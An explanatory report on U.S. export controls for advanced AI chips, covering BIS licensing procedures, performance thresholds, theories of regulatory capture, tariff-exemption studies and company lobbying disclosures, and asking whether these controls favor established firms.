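# Does company influence tilt U.S. chip export controls toward established firms?

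## What do the chip export rules cover, and who decides what they mean?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and of the machines that make them. The chip controls began in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export rules. Since then, anyone who wants to ship such a chip to China has generally needed a license, which is government permission for a particular export, often with conditions. The controls aim to limit the computing power available to China's military and AI companies.

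How strictly the controls limit sales depends on officials' decisions as well as the text of the rules. Officials decide which products a rule covers, whom to exempt and what to require in return for a license. Companies with sales at stake try to influence those decisions, which raises the question of whether the results favor incumbents, the firms already established in their markets when officials make a rule.

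The answer matters most to chip designers, cloud companies, toolmakers and frontier AI developers. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell AI accelerators, high-performance chips that benefit advanced AI applications, as the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS (SIA 2025). Most designers own no factories and pay a foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle buy accelerators in bulk, install them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and ASML in the Netherlands, sell chip factories the equipment that prints, etches and inspects circuits. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable models, buy or rent computing power and sell access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known independent developers.

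The groups overlap. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators, rents them out and trains the Gemini models on them. The groups' interests also differ. A license requirement that causes Nvidia to lose a Chinese customer may leave more chips for an American cloud company and slow a Chinese rival of an American AI developer.

### The statute and the agency

The legal basis for the chip export rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike the statutes before it, the act has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its central provisions, beginning with *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They apply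 to foreign persons as well as Americans, as long as the item falls under U.S. jurisdiction.

Congress also set goals for the president to pursue with this power, and those goals can conflict. They include keeping American technology from countries that may threaten national security, maintaining U.S. leadership in science and manufacturing, and strengthening the country's industrial base. A company that wants a looser rule can therefore argue that lost sales damage an industry Congress told the president to strengthen. Officials can't simply dismiss this argument, because it rests on the law as well as the company's interest in profit.

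The Secretary of Commerce runs export controls day to day and must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of controlled items, each with its own code. In its introduction to the EAR, BIS (2019) explained that the regulations cover any item that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls. *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, also from BIS, lists the State Department as controlling weapons and defense services, Treasury as administering embargoes and blacklists, and Energy as controlling certain technology. AI chips are commercial products, so BIS controls their export.

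Congress also freed BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and collect comments before the rule takes effect. BIS often issues an "interim final rule" and asks for comments after it takes effect, and sometimes it doesn't ask at all. So a company that wants to shape the first version of a rule generally has to reach officials before BIS publishes it.

### Which chips need a license

Entry 3A090 of the control list covers advanced AI chips. BIS gave the entry its present structure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly in response to comments on the 2022 version, and reprinted it in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Two numbers determine whether a chip is covered by the entry.

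Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how much arithmetic the chip can do. AI workloads consist mostly of one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and the formula starts from the peak rate of that operation, in trillions per second:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations on its datasheets. In practice, one can multiply the datasheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length to get the score. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

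Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that much of the industry used to train models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the H100 runs about twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score is the same. BIS assumes that a chip runs at the highest speed its maker claims in a manual or brochure for dense matrices. It excludes the faster speeds that some chips reach on "sparse" matrices, grids of numbers in which many entries are zero and the hardware can skip them. The H100's dense speed is the 989 trillion used here, which is half the highest speed Nvidia advertises for 16-bit numbers.

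Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimeters, the area of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with modern, non-planar transistors. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. The current limits combine the two measures:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
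| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first limit, so its density doesn't matter, but density does matter for slower chips. A data center chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 stays outside the entry only if its density is below 3.2, which requires an applicable die area of more than 500 square millimeters. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit falls to 1.6 and the required area rises to more than 1,500 square millimeters, well beyond what chipmakers can print as a single die. Nvidia has built products to fit under successive versions of these limits.

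The entry also depends on a chip's intended use. It does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centers. Two equally powerful chips can therefore face different rules because one company sells to gamers and the other to data centers. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor.

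Whether exporting a listed item requires a license also depends on the destination. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for three of BIS's country groups and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries. The group that comes up most often is D:5, which covers countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. BIS usually names Macau alongside this group.

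### How American rules reach chips made abroad

TSMC can make an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a server company can install it in Malaysia without the chip ever entering the United States, so an ordinary border control would miss both steps. BIS covers such cases with the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain foreign-made goods based on how they were produced.

The test starts with the technology behind the chip. A foreign-made chip can qualify if the chip, the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so nearly every leading accelerator meets this condition. The chip must also be a kind that the rule lists, such as a 3A090 accelerator. The last part of the test is the destination or buyer, which the version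 for advanced computing chips defines very broadly. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this version's worldwide scope in November 2026 while it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on global chip sales.

A chip that meets the test is "subject to the EAR", which gives BIS jurisdiction but doesn't by itself mean the seller needs a license. That depends on the destination and the customer, as it would for a shipment from California. BIS has several foreign direct product rules for different goods and buyers, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more.

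Foreign firms lobby in Washington because the rules reach beyond the United States. That reach also puts American toolmakers in an unusual position, since their machines help bring other companies' chips under U.S. law.

### Who decides on a license

BIS administers the system and, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) describes it, chairs a process that includes Defense, State and Energy. The steps appear in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing. (It still lists a fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government folded into the State Department in 1999.)

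Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, give notice of intent to deny it, return it, ask for more information or send it to the other agencies. Defense is concerned mainly with national security and regional stability, the official reason for controlling AI chips. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation. State has the longest list of concerns, from regional stability to human rights matters such as crime control equipment. Each agency has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must cite a legal basis, and if an agency misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

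Disagreements climb a ladder:

1. The Operating Committee takes the case, its chair decides, and the applicant may present information in person at an open session.
2. An agency that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can sign the appeal.
3. The next appeal, from the head of the agency, goes to the Export Administration Review Board, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair.
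4. The last goes to the president.

Under the rules, all this should take no more than 90 days. But that limit doesn't count time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant, negotiating changes or seeking assurances from a foreign government, so the real wait can be much longer. If BIS plans to refuse, it must tell the company in writing which changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The company then has 20 days to reply, which can start a negotiation.

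In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information about applications. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that officials at the reviewing agencies had at times recommended denial just to start the dispute process, where everyone got the additional information. A vote to deny therefore does not always mean that an agency opposed the application, so counts of agency objections cited in political fights can overstate the opposition.

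The formal procedure for licenses also doesn't show who controls the rules themselves. When BIS (2026) released its November rule on remote access to chips, it explained that two other offices had directed the work and written the text: the National Security Council, which is the president's security staff, and the Treasury Department. The statute requires Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies "as appropriate", but it gives Treasury no named part in reviewing licenses. A company that had talked only to BIS may well have missed the offices that decided what the rule said.

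### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

Officials review every license application, but the review policy varies. Under a "presumption of denial", their default answer is no, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", there is no default answer, and the agencies weigh the particular chip, buyer and use. Both policies still require a license, and case-by-case review doesn't guarantee approval.

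In January 2026, for example, BIS moved some chip exports to China and Macau from the first policy to the second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers won't face delays, that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the product. If the exporter neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before export, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial.

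The type of review also depends on the route. BIS applies case-by-case review to qualifying chips shipped from the United States to an end user in China. The presumption of denial remains if the same chips ship from a third country or go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place such as Singapore. The H100's TPP of 15,800 is far above the level that triggers a license requirement and well below the ceiling for case-by-case review.

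BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the change, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default. A presumption of denial therefore deters some companies from applying, so counts of refused applications will understate its effect. BIS also estimated that a license application takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That may be fair for the form, but it can hardly cover the supply data, customer screening and laboratory tests that an H200 exporter has to arrange. A large company can spread the cost of that work over many more chips than a small one can.

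### Where officials settle the meaning afterward

Published rules leave many questions open, and BIS answers them through several channels. These differ in who can start the process and how much of it others can see.

| Channel | Who may ask | Who decides | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product classification | Anyone unsure of an item's place on the list | BIS, joined by State and Defense for some parts and components | Normally nothing |
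| Advisory opinion | Anyone unsure how a rule applies | BIS | A selection, with names removed |
| Published guidance | No formal request; companies raise questions | BIS | The full text |
| "Is informed" letter | Nobody; BIS starts it | BIS | Nothing, unless the recipient discloses it |
| License conditions | The applicant, who can negotiate | BIS, with the reviewing agencies | Normally nothing |
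| License exception | No request needed from those who meet the terms | BIS, by rule | The terms, but not a list of users |
| Validated end-user approval | The customer, or an exporter | A committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The approved names and items |

The last column has blanks because Congress made license applications, requests for classifications and opinions, and BIS's answers confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would serve the national interest. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that a newcomer can't look up how BIS read a rule for an established competitor.

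Companies usually classify their own products under the control list. When they are unsure, they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide, which it will do within 14 days for up to six items per request. The company must supply technical specifications and either propose a classification, with reasons, or explain why it can't, so BIS often starts from the seller's own reading. If a company wants a part released from one of the broad catch-all entries, the State and Defense Departments must also agree.

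**Advisory opinions** cover more than the control list. A company can ask what any provision of the EAR means, or describe a planned deal and ask whether it needs a license and is likely to get one. BIS has 30 days to respond. A favorable answer does not bind BIS to grant the license later, but knowing which deals have a chance is still valuable. Congress barred fees for all such requests, so companies pay only for the engineers and lawyers who prepare them.

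**Published guidance**, such as answers to common questions on the BIS website, reaches every company at once, but it can arrive long after the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a license requirement from November 2023 still applied to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Many in the industry had been confused since May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. During that year, companies willing to risk a looser reading of the law could sell more than cautious ones.

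In an **"is informed" letter**, BIS tells one company that a certain export now needs a license. Congress let the Commerce Department tell companies of new license requirements this way, "individually by specific notice", or by amending a rule. The requirement in a letter binds the recipient at once, while a competitor with a similar product may be free to keep selling until it gets a letter too. The public tends to hear of these letters when a listed company has to warn its investors.

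**License conditions** tailor a license to a particular deal. BIS may cap the quantity and value, require reports or limit who can use the goods, and it may ask the applicant to accept conditions during the review. The exporter must then pass the conditions on to the parties they bind. A license usually lasts four years, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, which gives a company with many licenses good reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Officials at the reviewing agencies told the GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms, and the Commerce Department agreed with the GAO that it should consult the agencies before making such changes.

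**License exceptions** let anyone who meets the published terms export without applying for a license. Two of them, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, matter for chips near the edge of 3A090. These are the less powerful data center chips in paragraph b and very fast chips that their makers don't sell for data centers. Notified Advanced Computing requires the exporter to tell BIS before shipping. Advanced Computing Authorized requires no notice, and under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), it covers exports to two country groups of concern but not to China or Macau.

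An exception can also be written in general terms but benefit only some companies. In July 2026, BIS (2026) announced license-free access to advanced computing items for the government of the United Arab Emirates and for "approved commercial entities", so the effect on companies depends on which ones are approved.

Through **validated end-user approval**, the government explicitly selects customers that suppliers can ship listed items to without a license for each delivery. A customer must first pass a review of its business and security. The EAR also set a 30-day limit for these requests. The committee must approve a customer unanimously, so any one of the four departments can keep a company out. BIS then publishes the customer's name, its approved sites and the items it may receive, but not its application.

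## What would show that the rules favor established firms?

Companies can press their case at many points, from the drafting of a rule to the conditions on a single license. Saying that the results favor established firms involves three separate claims:

1. The companies had access. Officials met them, read their comments or took their calls.
2. The access changed a decision, so that officials did something they would not otherwise have done.
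3. The change helped incumbents against their rivals.

Access to officials leaves the best records, but it doesn't prove that a company changed a rule or that the change favored established firms. Officials may meet a company and turn it down, or meet it after they have already decided. Companies also lobby hardest when they have the most to lose, so the firm with the most meetings may be the one a rule hurts most. And a company can win a change that helps its rivals just as much. If Nvidia persuaded BIS to raise a performance limit, AMD and any startup with a chip under the new limit could benefit too.

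The third claim also depends on which rivals it refers to. A license to sell in China might help an American designer against Huawei, hurt an American cloud company that wanted the same chips, and make no difference to a startup. Congress partly intended American firms to gain over Chinese ones when it told the president to maintain U.S. leadership, so a better test is to compare established firms with their newer or smaller competitors, or with competitors from friendly countries.

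### Why companies might get the rules they want

The Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry may want state subsidies, but it often prefers control over entry, because new firms would take a share of the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

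Stigler's trucking example is closer to a chip performance limit. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits for four-wheel trucks where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. So a technical limit can serve a commercial purpose, though these limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better.

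The theory doesn't predict that the biggest firm always wins. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more weight in politics than in the market.

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, put money into a formal model of trade policy. Organized industries bid against one another, each offering contributions that depend on the policy the government picks. The government then picks the policy with the highest value of

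G = C + a × W

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of voters as a whole, and a is the weight the government puts on a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Take the simplest case, with one industry that would gain B from a policy that lowers total welfare by L, even after counting the industry's gain. The industry will pay at most B and the government wants at least a × L, so they can strike a deal only if B is greater than a × L.

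*Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) tested the model on U.S. trade protection in 1983. The pattern of protection fit the model, but the estimates of *a* were between 50 and 88, which makes the government seem surprisingly hard to buy. If *a* is 50, an industry that stood to gain $100 million could get its policy only if the net cost to the public was below $2 million. The fit may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which organized industries got protection whenever imports surged, and the standard test still produced estimates consistent with the bidding model.

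For an export control, L includes a risk to national security, and nobody knows the dollar value of that risk. A company may therefore have more success by persuading officials that L is small than by giving money. It could argue, for example, that Chinese buyers can already get a similar chip elsewhere.

That kind of persuasion relies on information. BIS already relies on sellers for information when it classifies their products, and perhaps only a chip's designer knows how easily it could alter the chip to fit under a new limit. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) models this channel for tariffs, where firms influence legislators through information as well as spending. Such information can improve a rule, since officials who misunderstand the hardware may set a limit in the wrong place. It can also tilt the rule toward large firms if only they can spare engineers to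 brief officials, who then hear little from other firms.

A rule can help an established firm while raising its costs if the rule raises rivals' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this argument in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a new requirement adds $1 to an established firm's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals' cost. If the market price then rises $3, the established firm earns $2 more on every unit it still sells. Compliance work can have this effect. A customer-screening program that costs $10 million regardless of sales comes to $10 a chip for a company that sells a million chips and $1,000 a chip for one that sells 10,000.

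Rules can favor established firms without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to exit. Both sets of rules had a public purpose, so an advantage for established firms is weak evidence that they asked for the rule.

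### What counts as proof of capture

Regulatory capture is the usual name for what critics suspect in such cases. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, they argue, one should:

- say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could refute;
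- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss set such a high standard because scholars had long accepted weak evidence. Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects. But nearly every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so the economist Roger Noll wrote that a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". Evidence of motive has a similar weakness. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out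 that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

Hardly any case fully meets the standard. Carpenter and Moss consider the airline board that Stigler wrote about the best American candidate, but even there they call the proof that the airlines caused the shift "elusive". They accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, but think false diagnoses are the more common error.

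Capture can also loosen rules, which is known as corrosive capture. Stigler worried mostly about the opposite, incumbents that use regulation to keep newcomers out. A chip designer that sells to China generally wants a looser rule, and if it gets one at the expense of national security, that may well be corrosive capture. But the looser rule doesn't favor established designers unless newcomers can't use it.

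The public interest is the hardest part to determine for export controls. People who agree on limiting China's military still disagree about whether selling China second-best chips helps or hurts that goal, and much of the evidence is classified.

### Who won exemptions from tariffs

The best data on company influence come from a related area of trade policy, tariffs. In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on most imports from China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) let companies request exemptions for particular products. It decided nearly 53,000 requests and published the results, so researchers could compare successful and unsuccessful applicants.

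Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 tariff exemption requests from publicly traded companies and found that 14.6 percent of the requests succeeded. They used a probit model to estimate how each factor changes the probability of approval. The main factors they tested were lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, measured relative to the company's assets. They also controlled for company size, profits, industry and type of product.

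A one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republicans, who held the White House, was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point rise in the chance of approval, and the same increase in contributions to Democrats with a 3.40-point drop. For lobbying, the rise was 2.15 points, but this result was less robust. It lost statistical significance when the model accounted for differences between states or for each company's exposure to political risk.

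These effects are large relative to the 14.6 percent success rate, but they changed few outcomes on balance. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending there would have been about 930 approvals in their sample instead of 1,024. That difference is net of some companies that lost an exemption because of their politics. The strongest influence by far was one of USTR's published criteria, whether a product was on a list drawn from China's "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. Products on that list almost never got an exemption.

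In *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025) studied 52,746 requests, including those from private companies. They read lobbying reports to find the companies that had lobbied on these particular tariffs and compared them with other applicants, holding constant company size, industry, location, campaign contributions and the technical details of the request. Companies that lobbied were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to succeed, against an overall success rate of 12.9 percent. The difference was small or absent for the smallest companies and grew with company size. Companies that owned subsidiaries in China, many of them quite large, did significantly worse whether they lobbied or not.

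These two studies come about as close as the literature gets to showing that access changes decisions, mainly for large firms. They explain the effect differently. Fotak and colleagues see an exchange of favors, because if officials were only responding to useful information, it is hard to see why giving money to Democrats would count against a company. Eldes and colleagues see lobbying mainly as a costly signal of how badly the tariff would hurt a company. On their account, officials could grant only a limited number of exemptions and gave them to big companies because more jobs were at stake. Both explanations may be partly right, since contributions and lobbying are different things. Neither team could assign lobbying at random, so some of the difference in outcomes may arise because companies with strong cases were more likely to lobby.

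The third claim has weaker support, because an exemption covered every importer of the product, no matter who applied for it. A small importer could benefit from a large competitor's lobbying if it bought the same goods.

Fotak and colleagues also ran their test on 14,671 requests for exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs, which rested on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, and found no link between political spending and approval. The Commerce Department handled these requests, an inspector general oversaw the process, and the public could comment on each request. The researchers attribute the difference to this oversight and openness. That is plausible, but about 89 percent of the steel and aluminum requests succeeded, which left little room for political spending to improve a firm's chances.

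### How far tariff exemptions resemble export licenses

Both programs let officials decide case by case whether a general restriction applies to a particular company's trade, and approval can be worth a lot. Fotak and colleagues estimate that one tariff exemption was worth about $51 million to the median company in their sample, based on how share prices moved around the decision. But the programs differ in ways that affect who can gain.

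| | Section 301 exemption | Export license |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | USTR alone | BIS, with Defense, State and Energy |
| What becomes public | The request and the decision | Normally nothing |
| Who benefits from a yes | Every importer of the product | The exporter and the parties to its deal |
| What a no means | The importer pays the tariff | The exporter can't make the sale |
| How long a yes lasts | One year, with possible renewal | Usually four years, though BIS can revoke it |

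Some of these differences make favoritism easier in export licensing. A license benefits one seller, so that company doesn't have to share the gain. Secrecy also keeps rivals, such as chip startups, from opposing licenses they don't know about. When companies asked Congress to suspend tariffs between 1999 and 2006, opposition from other firms lowered their odds of success, according to Fotak and colleagues' account of the work by Ludema and colleagues.

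Other differences make favoritism harder. A company that wins over the Commerce Department may still face objections from Defense, State or Energy. Officials also have a security mission, and approving the wrong sale could have worse consequences for them than losing a tariff payment. The tariff studies show that an American administration can let politics affect exemptions, but they cover only one administration and don't provide a percentage that applies to chips.

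No published study appears to have tested whether lobbying improves a company's chance of getting an export license. This is largely because license applications are confidential, and researchers can't compare companies that got licenses with those that didn't if they can't see who applied. Even with full records, statistical analysis would be difficult because so few companies design advanced AI chips. Researchers have to settle the question case by case, using drafts, dates, public comments, company filings and reporting.

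### What export controls have cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers did badly when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its lists of restricted parties. The best known of these is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a license to receive certain American goods. If the controls simply served established American firms, those firms should do well when BIS tightens them.

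The stock market part of the study covers 156 suppliers and 250 such events from 2010 to 2022. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what general market movements would predict. That comes to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to the comparison group, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, while investment did not change significantly. The suppliers dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, possibly because they feared the goods would reach listed ones. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the losses.

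Some of the business went to competitors. The listed Chinese companies took on more Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. The study's example is ASML, an established Dutch firm, which sold more chipmaking machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

The study is limited evidence on AI chips because it deals with lists of customers, while 3A090 restricts products by their performance, and because most of its events came before the chip controls of October 2022. It also compares suppliers of similar size, so it doesn't show whether small ones lost more than large ones. Salop and Scheffman's argument could therefore still hold, since a control can cost every American supplier money and still improve the position of the largest among them. The study does rule out the idea that export controls generally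 benefit the firms they cover.

### The tests for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare the decisions on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools from 2022 to 2026:

1. **Who asked?** The best evidence is a dated request for a specific change, in a public comment, a letter or a lobbying disclosure. It also matters who asked for the opposite, because some large companies wanted things that others opposed.
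2. **What changed?** A draft or earlier rule gives a baseline to compare with the final text. If officials adopted a company's wording or number soon after it asked, influence is more likely. If they had already announced the change, it is less likely.
3. **Who gained, relative to whom?** An incumbent's profit isn't enough. The change has to leave it better placed than a newer, smaller or foreign competitor, whether through the terms of the rule or through costs that weigh more on the competitor.
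4. **What else could explain it?** Officials may have had security reasons, a trade deal to protect, an ally to satisfy or too few staff to enforce a stricter rule.

These questions don't test whether a rule serves the public interest, so finding that it is skewed toward established firms is a weaker conclusion than finding capture. A rule can favor large companies and still be good policy, for instance if they are better at keeping chips from smugglers. The answers can also differ for the same rule. The evidence on the Section 301 exemptions supports a yes to the first two questions but gives little support for a yes to the third, because rivals shared the benefit. Peltzman's account of Dodd-Frank shows the reverse, with the market tilted toward large banks but no proof that they had asked for it.

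The fourth question is usually the hardest, because a company's wishes and an official's reasons often support the same decision. Cases where the two conflict are the most useful. If officials said they loosened a rule to get a trade deal and the deal then fell through, researchers can check whether they kept the rule loose. If officials cited security, researchers can check whether they refused the same company when it asked for something riskier.

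## How do companies put their case to officials?

In section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. BIS therefore does not have to collect comments before a rule takes effect, as section 553 of title 5 would otherwise require. Its rules also avoid most court challenges, because the right to judicial review in sections 701 to 706 does not apply.

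If a competitor shapes another agency's rule in private, a company can sue and argue that the agency's published reasons don't support the rule. A chip startup can't make that argument against BIS. It could still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but such claims are much harder to win.

Section 4820(h) keeps license files and evidence from investigations confidential, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request. Congressional committees and the GAO can get the files, but competitors can't. Officials may therefore hear only one side, which makes private contact more valuable than it would be at an agency that had to answer every argument in public.

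### Registered lobbying

Quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act are the most regular public record of companies' private contact with officials. Companies with in-house lobbyists report how much they spent on lobbying, which issues they raised, and which agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. They don't have to say which officials they met or what they asked for.

Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Under the heading of trade, it listed amendments to the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act and several bills. It reported contacting offices that included Commerce, Treasury, the National Security Council and the National Economic Council on these issues. It did not list Defense, State or Energy, the three departments that review license applications with BIS, although it contacted Defense and Energy on other subjects.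 The filing gives one total for five subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much went to export controls. The same is true of AMD, whose filing for the third quarter of 2025, quoted in Quiver Quantitative (2025), listed "export control rule changes" alongside corporate taxes and chip subsidies.

The disclosure law also leaves out much of the contact that matters for licenses. A conversation with an agency does not count as a "lobbying contact" if it concerns a filing that the agency must by law keep confidential, or the agency's own law enforcement inquiry. The first exclusion appears to cover a company's talks with BIS about its own license applications. Talks with most career staff don't count either, because the law covers only senior officials and political appointees. And people have to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20 percent of their work for a client or employer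 on lobbying, so a chief executive who spends less than that can phone a cabinet secretary without registering.

Several tallies of the disclosures allow a rough comparison of companies. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gives annual totals for Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) has a total for Amazon, and Applied Materials (2026) published its own. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) covers two quarters of 2025 for AMD and Anthropic. Most of the 2026 figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

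| Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 2.54 |
| AMD | – | 2.6 (April to September) | – |
| Applied Materials | 2.41 | 3.34 | – |
| Amazon | – | 17.89 | 4.36 (April to June) |
| Alphabet (2026: Google) | about 14.8 | 16.62 | about 6.5 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 5 |
| Oracle | – | – | about 2 (April to June) |
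| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 2.99 | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.9 (April to September) | 3.53 |

A dash means that these tallies don't cover the company for that period. The tallies also count different things. For example, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.10 million for Alphabet in 2025 instead of $16.62 million. Companies may use either the disclosure law's definition of lobbying or the tax code's, and Nvidia uses the tax code's.

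According to Issue One, Nvidia's recent run of federal lobbying began only in December 2022, two months after BIS issued the first chip controls. Nvidia spent about $600,000 from then until the end of 2023, while Applied Materials, which already had an established lobbying operation, spent $1.91 million in 2022 and $1.99 million in 2023. Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023.

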